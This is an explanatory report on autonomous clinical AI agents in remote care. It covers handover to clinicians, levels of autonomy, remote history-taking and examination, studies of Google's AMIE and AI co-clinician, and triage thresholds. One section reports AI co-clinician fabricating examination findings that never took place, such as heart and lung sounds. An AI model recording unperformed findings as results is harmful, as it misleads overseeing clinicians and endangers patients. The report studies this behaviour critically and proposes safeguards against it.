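# Autonomous clinical agents in remote care: design requirements and handover to human clinicians

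## What a remote clinical agent does and where a human takes over

A clinical agent is software that works towards a clinical goal over several steps with a patient, choosing its own questions or actions as it goes. It is now usually built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Developers connect the model to tools so the agent can read a medical record, receive a blood-pressure reading, draft a prescription or call a clinician. Remote care is care in which the patient and clinician are in different places. They may communicate live, by video, phone or chat, or with a delay, as when a patient leaves a message or a nurse checks readings from a home device the next morning.

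When an agent provides remote care, the patient talks to software first, and a remote clinician takes over some cases or part of every case. This arrangement is most attractive where clinicians are scarce. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, according to ARPA-H, a federal health research agency that is paying three teams to build agents for patients with heart failure.

Triage means sorting patients by how soon and where they need care. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. A handover transfers a case, the information about it and the authority to decide from the agent to a clinician, or back. An agent that forwards a summary to a doctor but keeps advising the patient has not handed over the case, because it has kept the authority to decide. An escalation is a handover made because the case is urgent, unsafe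 or beyond the agent's limits. The overseeing clinician is the licensed human who reviews the agent's cases or takes them over.

### One case, from first message to follow-up

A 58-year-old with diabetes lives two hours from the nearest hospital. Late one night, the patient reports indigestion, nausea and sweating in a health service's chat, which no clinician has joined yet. Indigestion usually has a harmless cause, but these three symptoms can also be signs of a heart attack. Diabetes makes that possibility harder to dismiss because it raises the risk of heart disease and can damage the nerves that carry pain, so a heart attack may come without the familiar crushing chest pain.

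The agent first establishes who is writing, where the patient is and whether the service covers the case. The patient's location may determine where an ambulance goes. The agent may already need to hand over to a human at this stage. Utah has allowed several companies to test clinical agents under state supervision, and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists events that force a tool to stop and hand over. These include a mismatch in the patient's identity or record, signs of a worsening condition and any safety concern.

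Next, the agent must ask about red flags, which are symptoms or signs that suggest a dangerous condition. Here they include pressure in the chest, breathlessness, faintness, and pain spreading to the arm, jaw or back. For this patient, though, the opening message and the diabetes are arguably enough to escalate before any further question, because the hospital is two hours away and ten minutes of careful history-taking would delay treatment further. The agent should then direct the patient to the emergency number, or place the call itself, and bring in the overseeing clinician at the same time.

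If the answers had been reassuring and the patient younger and healthy, the agent would go on to take a fuller history, covering medicines, earlier illnesses and any readings from devices at home. A clinician may have to step in if the answers conflict or the question needs an examination that can't be done over chat. The agent uses the history to form a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the problem, and to rate the urgency. If it cannot tell a harmless explanation from a dangerous one, it should leave the case to a clinician, which is called deferral.

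The agent then makes a plan, which may be advice, a test, an appointment or a prescription. Many services require a clinician to approve the plan before any of it takes effect. Another professional, such as a pharmacist, can still stop it after approval. Utah requires the companies in its prescribing pilots to give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional. The agent should also tell the patient which changes mean they need to seek help, how fast and where (safety-netting).

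The case stays open overnight, and the next morning the agent messages the patient to ask how the night went. If the patient replies that things are worse, triage reopens. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the patient may have slept well or may be unable to reach the phone, so the service has to decide in advance who calls and after how long. The case closes only when someone has recorded an outcome.

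A patient may also ask for a human at any of these points. In its account of a Utah pilot for renewing psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce lists a request for human review as grounds for immediate escalation, alongside suicidality, mania and pregnancy. Clinicians can also hand patients back to the agent. A hospital doctor who has treated the 58-year-old with the help of the agent's notes might return the patient to the agent for daily check-ins, and the agent then needs the doctor's decisions.

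### Who has to act before something happens

A clinician is *in the loop* when the agent's actions take effect only after the clinician approves them. A clinician is *on the loop* when the agent acts without waiting for approval, but the clinician watches and can stop it. A clinician is *out of the loop* when the agent acts and no human can prevent it, although one may read the record later.

Suppose the agent wrongly settles on acid reflux and is about to recommend an antacid. With a doctor in the loop, the patient gets no advice until the doctor approves it, and that delay is also dangerous. With a doctor on the loop, the advice goes out unless the doctor notices the words "sweating" and "diabetes" in time. With the doctor out of the loop, the patient takes the antacid and goes to bed. The three arrangements differ in what happens when a clinician doesn't respond, which is likely at night.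 This is a reason to treat reassurance and alarm differently. An agent should never need permission to call for help, though it may well need permission to tell this patient to stay at home.

Live supervision puts the clinician on the loop. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) describes a Boston study of AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations, in which a doctor watched every chat and could interrupt it. Review before release puts the clinician in the loop. Review after the fact leaves the clinician out of the loop for the current patient and mainly protects later ones.

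The way a system is officially meant to be used may differ from how it is used in practice. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, classify a system as semi-autonomous if people act on its results without mandatory review, typically because of workload or missing infrastructure. They call a diagnostic system an autonomous agent if it analyses a patient's data without real-time input from a clinician, produces a result meant for action, and has no mandatory human review between result and action. This test depends on what happens in the clinic, regardless of what the vendor calls the product.

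Researchers also rank systems by level of autonomy, but their scales differ, so what a product advertised as "level 3" can do depends on the scale used. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, define four, starting with software that only explains medical terms. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) has six levels, and *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three.

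| Scale | Levels | Meaning of level 3 | Human's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 0–3 | Agent plans, prepares actions and queues them for sign-off | In the loop |
| *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* | 0–5 | System works alongside humans as a collaborator | Shared work, approval unspecified |
| Feng and colleagues | 1–5 | Agent plans and acts; user gives feedback and direction | Roughly on the loop |
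| *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* | 1–3 | Agent runs the whole workflow and escalates exceptions | Mostly out of the loop |

Feng and colleagues' scale must be applied to medicine with care, because it defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. In remote care that is the patient, but the authority to approve a treatment belongs to a clinician who may never have given the agent any input. At level 3, the user may also have no way to take direct control. A clinical agent needs to provide one, because without it a handover cannot transfer the authority to decide.

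Their central argument does carry over. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what a system is capable of: developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, and let a modest one run unattended on a narrow task. The same goes for how developers build an agent. Atman Health (2026), one of the companies with ARPA-H money, uses a language model to talk to patients and interpret records, but leaves clinical decisions to a fixed engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria, which should give the same answer every time. The company wants this hybrid to adjust heart medicines with considerable independence. Another developer could give a language model all the reasoning and still require a doctor to sign each result. (Atman's description is an announcement of work to come, without patient results.)

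Clinical agents have so far been complex in design but have done fairly little on their own. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of language-model agents published between October 2023 and June 2025. About 82% had fully implemented a multi-agent design, in which several software agents divide the work, but about 59% had implemented nothing for treatment planning and prescribing. About 92% lacked event-triggered activation, the ability to start work when something happens, without being asked. An agent without this ability would not notice that a patient had failed to answer a morning message.

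### From rule-based programs to language-model agents

Diagnostic programs date back to the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN for patients with serious infections. It used several hundred if-then rules to suggest the likely bacteria and a suitable antibiotic, and it could show the rules behind its advice. But a doctor had to examine the patient and type in answers to the program's questions, and MYCIN never entered routine care.

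Remote triage developed separately, by telephone. Nurses followed protocols, first on paper and later on screen, that put the most dangerous possibilities first and linked each answer to a level of urgency. England made this a national service with NHS Direct in 1998. Nurses asked the protocol's questions but could overrule it if, for example, they heard a caller gasping. Symptom checkers then put similar questions on websites and apps, without a nurse. Patients received a list of possible conditions and advice on where to go, and had to take their case to a clinician themselves.

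Early machine learning models each did one task, such as reading a scan or predicting a complication. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, trace the development from these to large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and then to agents that combine such models with memory, tools and sequences of actions. In remote care, this allowed software to take a complaint in the patient's own words and choose the next question accordingly. Baydili and colleagues conclude that testing should now cover the whole system of models, tools and people. An agent that correctly identifies a possible heart attack still fails if it sends the warning to an inbox that nobody checks before 8 a.m.

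### Where things stand in December 2026

Most systems in use still assist clinicians. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians, researchers and other professionals in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly all described continuing human oversight, and the authors concluded that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings. The tools that had become popular wrote notes, dealt with billing and insurers, or made suggestions. One professor described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five. The clinician still reviewed the result before any change took effect. The interviewees attributed the limits on autonomy to liability and regulation as well as errors.

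Interviews with twenty people, some of them referred by other interviewees, can show what those people have come across but not that something exists nowhere, least of all outside their own country. Brown and Yamoah point to tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can read chest X-rays without a trained reader on site, and to chatbots in Ghana that take symptoms by mobile phone and issue risk ratings or referrals without a clinician. The X-ray software asks no questions and is hardly an agent in the sense used here, but the chatbots come closer. Brown and Yamoah worked from published literature and did not observe the services, so it is unclear how often a clinician steps in afterwards. Partial autonomy is also under trial. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 184 of 8,532 registered studies, about 2%, in which a system adjusts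 something like an infusion or a ventilator without a human authorising each change. A registered study is still some way from routine use, though, and adjusting an infusion does not involve taking a patient's history.

Since the interviews, the main change has been in what a regulator will permit. One interviewee, a doctoral student in biomedical data science, doubted that anyone would want agents to go from diagnosing a patient to prescribing a medicine. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering this for acne in Utah, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The state had already let another company, Doctronic, start renewing existing prescriptions in January. Both pilots began with clinicians checking the agent's work. Doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic refill in July, as Perrone reported in *Is AI ready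 to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and a physician checks Nolla's early prescriptions before they go out. What is new is that both agreements allow the company to drop that prior check if the results are good enough. The interviewees' account still fits most of medicine, but it no longer covers everything a state will authorise.

Utah is unusual. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that other states spent the year restricting autonomous clinical decisions and requiring providers to tell patients about AI tools. Utah itself has kept emergency and acute care out of its pilots, so they would not cover the 58-year-old with indigestion. The closest project to an agent for such a patient is ARPA-H's heart-failure programme, whose teams have 24 months from their contract awards, announced in September 2026, to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration.

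An agent that is to answer this patient's message safely would have to meet these requirements:

- It takes a history that brings out the sweating, the diabetes and the current medicines, and obtains whatever physical findings a patient alone at home can supply.
- It rates the urgency correctly, without missing the heart attack and without sending everyone with indigestion on a two-hour drive.
- It recognises when a case is beyond it, even when a plausible answer is ready.
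- At handover the clinician receives what is needed to act at once, and everyone involved can tell who now decides.
- The patient gets an explanation clear enough to act on at night, and the clinician gets one that allows a quick check.
- The overseeing clinician has the time, the information and the power to catch the agent's mistakes from a distance.
- Any authority to prescribe or treat has fixed limits, which the software enforces whatever the patient asks for.
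- An identifiable person or organisation answers for each decision, including those made while the case is passing from agent to clinician.

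## Taking a history and examining the patient at a distance

A doctor who sees the 58-year-old with indigestion in a clinic learns from the history, which is what the patient reports, and from the physical examination, which is what the doctor finds by looking, listening, touching and measuring. A remote agent can take an almost full history but can do only part of the examination, and it has to rely on the patient to carry out much of that part.

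### How an agent runs the conversation

The agent should begin with an open question, such as what has been troubling the patient tonight, and give the patient time to answer. Open questions bring out details that specific questions might miss. The agent uses the answer to draw up a working differential diagnosis, which it revises as the conversation goes on. For the 58-year-old, the list might include acid reflux, gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining), gallstones, low blood sugar caused by diabetes medicine, and a heart attack.

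The agent then asks narrower questions to separate these candidates. Asking whether the discomfort gets worse on the stairs is more useful than asking more about the nausea, which every condition on the list can cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a heart attack is 10% and the chance of reflux 90%, and that 60% of patients with a heart attack would answer yes, against 20% of those with reflux. Out of 1,000 patients, 60 with a heart attack and 180 with reflux would say yes, so a yes raises the chance of a heart attack to 60 in 240, or 25%. A no lowers it to 40 in 760, or about 5%, which is still far too high to tell a patient to go to bed. The agent therefore has to consider the harm of missing a condition as well as its likelihood, and keep asking about the heart even when reflux is more likely.

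How long the agent should keep asking questions depends on the disease, which it has not yet identified. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 80 conversations between MIRA, an agent that works in a hospital's electronic records, and a patient simulated by software. Generally, fewer than half of the patient's statements were relevant to the diagnosis. In appendicitis, all the relevant information had emerged by the middle of the conversation, but in pancreatitis and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) it continued to emerge until the end. Real patients may differ, but this pattern is a reason not to stop at the first plausible diagnosis, unless the answers already justify an emergency call.

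Before giving routine advice, the agent should summarise what it has understood and ask what is wrong or missing. If the summary includes "no chest pain", the 58-year-old can reply that it isn't pain exactly, more a tightness. This step matters more for software than for a doctor, because patients may tell software less. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which people who believed they were talking to a chatbot described their symptoms less well than those who believed they were talking to a physician.

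### Why AMIE (Video) divides the work among three agents

Typed chat gives an agent time to reason, but in a video call a long silence feels like a lost connection, a worry that actors reported when they tested Google's AMIE on video. Careful reasoning and close inspection of the video both take time. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, write that a single agent cannot currently reason deeply, watch continuously and reply at the speed of conversation. AMIE (Video), which Google presented in August 2026, therefore splits these jobs among three agents built on the company's Gemini models.

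Of the three agents, only the Talker speaks with the patient. It waits for a long enough silence after the patient speaks, generates a reply, and keeps listening while it talks so the patient can interrupt. To stay fast, it does very little reasoning and looks at only the last five seconds of video. It also has the full conversation and the latest notes from the other two agents.

The Planner runs in the background and keeps a summary of the symptoms, the differential diagnosis, a draft plan and a list of goals for the conversation. A goal may be a question to ask (when did the pain start, and does it spread?), a movement for the patient to perform, or a warning to give before the call ends. The Planner updates this record whenever the patient says something new, but it runs its full reasoning at most once every ten seconds of dialogue.

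The Perception agent continuously reviews the sound and video over a longer stretch than the Talker does and adds its findings to a running list. If the patient coughs in the first minute, the cough stays on the list long after it has dropped out of the Talker's five seconds of video.

The Talker never waits for the other two, so its reply may use notes that are one turn out of date. If the 58-year-old mentions an aching jaw, the Talker may still be following a plan written for indigestion. Nagda and colleagues reduce this risk by having the Planner set broad goals that rarely change and by instructing the Talker to deal with discrepancies. A delay of one turn is harmless for most complaints but could do harm when the patient reports an aching jaw, so developers should give the Talker a short list of red flags that it must act on without waiting for the Planner.

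The division of labour cut the average wait for a reply in simulated conversations to 2.6 seconds, from 21.4 seconds in an earlier design where the agents took turns. It also improved the content. In 20 simulated consultations, the full system earned 87% of the available points and the Talker alone earned 71%. In 500 short tests of whether the system noticed a sign and responded sensibly, the full system scored 59% and the Talker alone 42%, and most of the gain came from the Perception agent. A language model did the grading, so these scores are better for comparing versions of AMIE than for judging how good any version is.

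AMIE also did poorly on some of the short tests. It scored 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary eye movement that can point to a problem in the inner ear or the brain, 24% on tremor, and 29% on reading a patient's mood. It sometimes detected a problem, such as poor sound, but did nothing about it. Only the end of the patient's speech triggers a reply, so AMIE cannot interrupt, as a doctor would, when the patient does a movement wrongly.

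### AMIE (Video) against primary care doctors

Nagda and colleagues tested the system in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which medical schools use to assess students. Trained actors play patients from a script, and examiners score the consultation. Fifteen actors performed 100 scenarios three times each, once with AMIE on video, once with a text-only version of AMIE, and once with one of ten primary care doctors on video. Twenty other primary care doctors scored all 300 consultations. The researchers did not tell them which arm a recording came from, but AMIE's synthetic voice made it fairly easy to guess.

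Each scenario had its own checklist worth 20 points. In one scenario, a harmless counterpart to the running case, a 38-year-old has had a dull upper-abdominal ache and nausea for a week and has been taking ibuprofen almost daily for a sore knee. Six points are for the history, four for observation and examination, four for reasoning, four for treatment and two for communication. An agent could earn all 20 without asking about chest pain, since the dangerous alternatives on the checklist are an ulcer, bleeding and cancer. That is reasonable for this patient, but the same interview could miss a heart attack in the 58-year-old from the running case.

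| Measure | AMIE (Video) | AMIE (Text) | Doctors on video | p-value, AMIE (Video) against doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 91% | 90% | 77% | 0.039 |
| Correct diagnosis in top three | 98% | 97% | 90% | 0.18 |
| History-taking | 86% | 85% | 78% | 0.0012 |
| Observation and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Guiding the patient through an examination | 72% | 51% | 39% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
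| Whole checklist | 83% | 75% | 68% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the two were equally good. Nagda and colleagues adjusted theirs for the number of comparisons they made. But the calculation treats the 100 scenarios as the sample, and the third arm had only ten doctors, with an average of 4.5 years' experience since finishing their training. The very small p-values therefore make it very likely that AMIE outscored these ten, but they are weaker evidence about doctors in general.

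AMIE's lead in diagnosis is the less certain part of the result, because it is only just statistically significant for the top diagnosis and not significant for the top three. AMIE and the doctors gave their diagnoses in the same questionnaire. AMIE filled it in after the call, when it no longer had to be fast and could write several drafts and combine them. A real service could do this too, as long as the patient can wait.

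AMIE's lead in examination is much larger, partly because the doctors attempted it less often. They mostly asked questions instead, perhaps because they are used to examining people in person. Even the text-only version of AMIE, which could not see the patient, scored higher than the doctors for guiding patients through an examination. Video raised AMIE's score for observation and examination by 33 percentage points over text, but raised its rate of correct first diagnoses by only one point.

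Nagda and colleagues suggest two reasons for this: the history alone settles most outpatient diagnoses, and the text version already scored close to the maximum on these scenarios. Video may matter more when it contradicts what the patient says, for example when a patient names one medicine while holding up a bottle of another. The scenarios were not designed to test such conflicts, so the study cannot show how much seeing the patient would help an agent in those cases.

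Using actors also limited the study. The researchers could include only conditions that a healthy person can act, so they left out skin disease, children, pregnancy and intimate examinations. Half of the actors were roughly 40 or younger, while severe heart and lung disease mostly affects older people, who may also have trouble hearing or using video calls. Actors also describe an illness in a more orderly way than most people describe their own. In the Boston study of AMIE's text version, real patients rated the system's empathy considerably lower than actors had.

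The doctors also had to keep their cameras off, to match an agent without a face. This may have weakened their rapport with patients, and they could not demonstrate movements. Google's accounts of the actors' views do not quite agree. Nagda and colleagues write that the actors preferred the doctors for building rapport and partnership, while Palepu and Schaekermann write that the actors rated AMIE favourably on rapport. AMIE scored 81% for rapport and the doctors 82%; for partnership, the scores were 66% and 74%. Neither difference was significant. The actors did rate AMIE higher for assessing and explaining their condition.

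The examiners described a kind of mistake that matters when a clinician is remote. In one consultation, the patient moved the left knee when the problem was in the right, and AMIE did not notice. A record of that examination would show a healthy knee because the patient had moved the wrong one.

### Why an earlier study favoured the doctors

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, May 2026) reported the opposite result for an earlier system, AI co-clinician, three months before AMIE (Video). The two teams shared several researchers. The study used 120 simulated encounters, based on 20 scenarios, to compare AI co-clinician with a version that lacked its planning agent, with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and with three physicians. On the case-specific checklists, the physicians earned 85% of the points, AI co-clinician 69%, GPT-Realtime 35%, and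 AI co-clinician without its planner 25%, so the planner accounted for most of the system's score.

AI co-clinician and the physicians both scored 92% for triage. The physicians scored higher in physical examination (73% against 51%) and in asking about red flags (87% against 67%). The gap was widest in a general rating of how well each took the past medical history (93% against 39%). In the running case, the diabetes would come up in that part of the interview.

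*AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026), the announcement of the project, presents the result more favourably, reporting that the system was comparable to or better than physicians in 68 of 140 areas (seven skills in each of 20 scenarios). The system was ahead in 19 areas and level in 49, and the physicians were ahead in 72.

Some of its examinations worked well. It watched a patient use an asthma inhaler, spotted that the patient had not shaken it and was holding it too far from the mouth, and coached the patient through the correct technique. It traced a supposed back pain to the shoulder by having the patient hold out an arm and lift. Other examinations failed in ways that a doctor's would not. It told a patient whose eye muscles were tiring to "follow my finger", although it had no finger. When another patient pointed to the navel, it misidentified the site of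 the pain as higher up and based its next questions on that mistake.

The scenario closest to the running case was unstable angina, a reduced blood supply to the heart that can precede a heart attack. AI co-clinician routinely cut the conversation short and insisted that the patient go to the emergency room. Shah and colleagues criticise it for not naming the next tests, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. For a patient alone at home, ending the interview early was arguably the best thing the system did, though the missing tests would be a fair criticism of a doctor's handover to a colleague.

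Several things changed between the two studies, and each could have helped AMIE:

- **The system.** AI co-clinician had a Talker and a planner but no Perception agent, and it used older models. Nagda and colleagues also ran the earlier design with a newer model in their automated tests, and the three-agent design still did substantially better.
- **The doctors.** Shah and colleagues used three attending physicians from two academic hospitals, who knew that they were being compared with software. The later study used ten primary care doctors, most of them early in their careers.
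- **The patients and examiners.** In the earlier study, ten resident physicians played the patients and scored each encounter themselves, knowing when they had talked to a human. The later study used professional actors and a separate panel of examiners for the checklists.
- **The scenarios.** Shah and colleagues picked 20 cases in which something visible or audible was critical to the diagnosis. The later set was broader and included ten patients whose complaint had already gone away.

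Hiding the doctors' faces cannot explain the reversal, because both studies hid them. The agent's examination score rose from 51% in the earlier study to 74% in the later one, while the doctors' score fell from 73% to 47%. The checklists differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the doctors' decline is about as large as the agent's improvement. AMIE (Video) is probably a better examiner than AI co-clinician was, but its lead over doctors seems to depend a good deal on which doctors they are and how much examining they expect to do on a video call.

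### What a camera, a patient and a home device can supply

Nagda and colleagues sorted physical examination findings by how feasible they are over video, from those usually observable on an ordinary call to those that can't be observed on one at all. When designing an agent, it helps to sort them by how the agent would get them.

| Source of the finding | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and microphone | Distress, breathlessness while speaking, slurred speech, a drooping face, an unsteady walk | Pallor, sweating and blue lips depend on lighting and skin tone; a call may not carry a faint wheeze |
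| Patient following instructions | Exact place of the pain, range of movement, one arm drifting downwards, tenderness when the patient presses | Patient may use the wrong side or press too lightly; strength and joint stability are hard to judge |
| Home device | Pulse, blood pressure, blood glucose, oxygen level; with special kits, heart and lung sounds or a view of the eardrum | Patient must own the device and place it correctly |
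| Trained hands or equipment on site | Deep pressure on the abdomen, tapping the chest, reflexes, intimate examinations | Not available remotely |

Home devices can make up for some of what a camera misses. A connected stethoscope sends heart and lung sounds to a clinician or to software, and similar kits include an instrument for looking into the ear. Nagda and colleagues class listening to the chest, looking into the ear and measuring oxygen as impossible over video without such devices. Neither of the two video studies tested an agent with a connected stethoscope, so they don't show how well an agent could guide a patient in placing one, or tell a faint heartbeat from a badly held stethoscope. An agent must also account for what a device cannot measure. Many smartwatches record a simple ECG that can pick up an irregular rhythm, but ruling out a heart attack takes blood tests and a full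 ECG with electrodes across the chest, usually repeated, so an agent should not reassure the 58-year-old on the basis of a normal watch reading.

A helper at the patient's side can widen what the agent can examine. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *StrokeGuard*, which guides a relative through the standard face, arm and speech test for a suspected stroke. The relative films the patient smiling, then raising both arms, then repeating a sentence, and separate video models score each step. One agent conducts the test, and another answers the relative's questions but cannot change the results. This separation prevents the system from recording a question as a finding. In one of the paper's examples, before the patient has smiled, a relative asks whether a crooked smile would be serious. A single chatbot records a facial abnormality and moves on to the arms, whereas StrokeGuard answers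 the question and asks for the video.

The evidence for StrokeGuard is still limited. Twelve people aged 20 to 39 took part in the study. Half used StrokeGuard and half used a paper form, with an actor of about 70 playing the patient. The StrokeGuard group finished in 81 seconds on average, compared with 116 for the paper group, and found the task easier. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the system recognised strokes correctly.

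The 58-year-old's opening message is reason enough to call an ambulance, so the agent examines the patient while the ambulance is on its way and does not cancel the call, whatever it finds. It asks the patient to unlock the front door if that takes only a few steps, then sit down and switch on the camera near a lamp. Next it asks when the discomfort began and goes through the red flags for a heart attack. It also asks about allergies and which medicines the patient takes, especially any for diabetes or blood clots, because the ambulance crew will need to know.

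The guided examination is short. The patient uses one hand to show where the discomfort is, then says a full sentence so the agent can hear whether they run out of breath. If a glucose meter is within reach, the patient takes a reading, since low blood sugar can also cause sweating and nausea and needs its own treatment. A blood-pressure cuff is useful if it is in the same room. The agent does not ask the patient to walk about or climb stairs. It also does not examine the abdomen, because tenderness there would not rule out a heart attack and so would not change the next step.

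### "Not examined" and "normal" are different findings

Shah and colleagues found that AI co-clinician sometimes reported the results of examinations that had never taken place, including sounds that only a stethoscope could have picked up. They call this "contextual completion", in which the model fills in what a patient with the suspected disease would probably show. The invented finding then seems to confirm that diagnosis. A clinician who takes over could also be mildly reassured by a false report that the patient's heart and lungs sound normal, when nobody has listened to them.

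An invented finding is hard to catch from a distance because it is usually plausible. Doctors make this error too. In the AMIE (Video) study, the examiners judged that AMIE and the doctors each avoided making things up in 93% of cases. But a fault in an agent can affect every patient it assesses, whereas a busy doctor who writes "lungs clear" out of habit does so for one patient at a time.

Shah and colleagues recommend that agents separate what they observed, what the patient reported and what they inferred. Those labels cover findings that exist. An agent also needs an explicit entry for findings that do not, because a clinician in a hurry may take a blank for a normal result. After the examination above, part of the record might look like this:

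| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Speaks in full sentences | Heard on the call, 23:42 |
| Sweating | Present | Reported by the patient; picture too dark to confirm |
| Blood glucose | 9.1 mmol/L | Patient's own meter, read aloud, 23:45 |
| Blood pressure | Not measured | No cuff within reach |
| Heart and lung sounds | Not examined | No stethoscope |
| Abdomen | Not examined | Left out on purpose |
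| ECG | Not done | Needs the ambulance crew or a hospital |

Every item must start as "not examined" and change to "normal" or "abnormal" only when the agent attaches a moment in the video, an answer from the patient or a reading from a device as evidence. If an attempt fails, for instance because the patient moves the wrong knee, it should stay visible as a failed attempt. The surrounding software should enforce these rules. Instructing the language model not to invent findings is also useful, but it relies on the same model that might invent a finding to notice that the evidence is missing.

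StrokeGuard already works in roughly this way. Each of its three tests has a slot that starts as "pending" and then holds either a relative's written description or a result from video, together with its source. If filming fails, the relative can describe what happened for that step alone, and the report marks the evidence as weaker and gives the reason. New evidence can replace old evidence only if it ranks at least as high, and video ranks above text. This rule stops a vague remark from erasing a good recording, but it could also hide a change for the worse. If the video shows a steady arm and the relative writes ten minutes later that the arm has gone limp, the slot keeps the video result. A clinical agent should store both entries with their times, because in a stroke or a heart attack the change may be the most important finding.

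### After the first diagnosis

Much of medicine is caring for people whose diagnosis is already known, which requires other skills. The agent has to detect what has changed since the last visit, check whether the treatment is working and adjust the plan to current guidelines. Google has extended AMIE to do this. *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* (Schaekermann, 2026) summarises a study published in *Nature* in June. One agent talks with the patient across several appointments, while a second draws up the plan using hundreds of pages of guidelines and drug information. Specialists compared its plans with those of 21 primary care doctors without knowing which were which. AMIE matched the doctors in overall management reasoning, and its plans were more precise and closer to the guidelines. Because the patients were again actors, the study tested whether the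 plans were sound but not whether they improved health outcomes such as blood pressure.

MIRA, the agent in Kather's study, can also act within a patient's record. After interviewing a simulated patient, it can request an examination, order blood tests and scans, prescribe medicines, arrange procedures and admit the patient to hospital. It sends each request in the data format that hospital systems use to exchange information. The test cases came from the records of 574 real hospital patients with one of eight diagnoses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism.

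This arrangement spares MIRA the main difficulty of remote care. When it requests a physical examination, it receives the findings of a hospital doctor who examined the patient in person. When it requests a test that nobody performed, the software returns "N/A" or a message that the examination was not possible, so a missing result is not presented as normal. But a remote agent with access to the 58-year-old's record might find a normal heart examination from a check-up in the spring. It would have to show the clinician the date of that examination and leave tonight's entry as "not examined".

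## Deciding how urgent the case is

Deciding how soon and where a patient needs care is separate from naming the disease. Asthma may call for a repeat prescription next week or an ambulance now, depending on how well the patient is breathing. An agent can also get the urgency right without knowing the cause. The 58-year-old with indigestion needs an ambulance even if the agent ranks acid reflux first, because the agent can't rule out a heart attack.

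Language models have tended to be better at diagnosis than at judging urgency. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave three models full descriptions of ten medical scenarios. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right level of care in only 56.3%. The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a model could name any of several relevant conditions but had to choose the one correct level of care out of five, and the models date from 2024. Even so, a developer who tests only an agent's diagnoses will not find out whether it directs patients to the right level of care.

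### How likely an emergency has to be

Let *p* be the probability that a case is an emergency. If the agent escalates and there is no emergency, the cost is *C_f*, which covers the ambulance, the patient's fright and the hospital's time. If the agent does not escalate and there is an emergency, the cost is *C_m*, which may be the patient's life. The expected cost of escalating is therefore (1 − *p*) × *C_f*, and the expected cost of not escalating is *p* × *C_m*. The agent should escalate when the second is larger, which works out as:

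*p* > *C_f* / (*C_f* + *C_m*)

The threshold for escalating depends only on how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless escalation. If it is fifty times as bad, the agent should escalate whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should therefore escalate even when it estimates a 97% chance that nothing is seriously wrong.

With the invented numbers from the interview above, the 58-year-old started with a 10% chance of a heart attack, five times the threshold. If the patient says that stairs do not make the discomfort worse, the chance falls to about 5%. A second equally reassuring answer would bring it to 2.7%, and a third to 1.4%. So the agent would need three reassuring answers before it could suggest staying at home, assuming each answer adds independent information. Diabetes makes that assumption doubtful, because nerve damage could explain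 every "no" about pain. So the agent should still escalate before it asks these questions.

The ratio of fifty is a value judgement that the service and its clinicians must make before the agent sees any patients. At a ratio of twenty, the threshold would be 4.8%, and one reassuring answer would leave the 58-year-old barely above it. Real services also have more than two options. A call from a nurse on duty takes far fewer resources than an ambulance, so the agent should request one at a much lower probability of danger. The formula is also only as good as the value of *p* put into it, which depends on calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove right.

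### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000 patients contact the service and 2% of them have an emergency. The agent has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it escalates 95% of the emergencies, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it wrongly escalates 10% of the other cases.

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 19 | 98 | 117 |
| Agent does not escalate | 1 | 882 | 883 |
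| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 117 escalations, about 16%, are real emergencies. Patients without an emergency outnumber those with one 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

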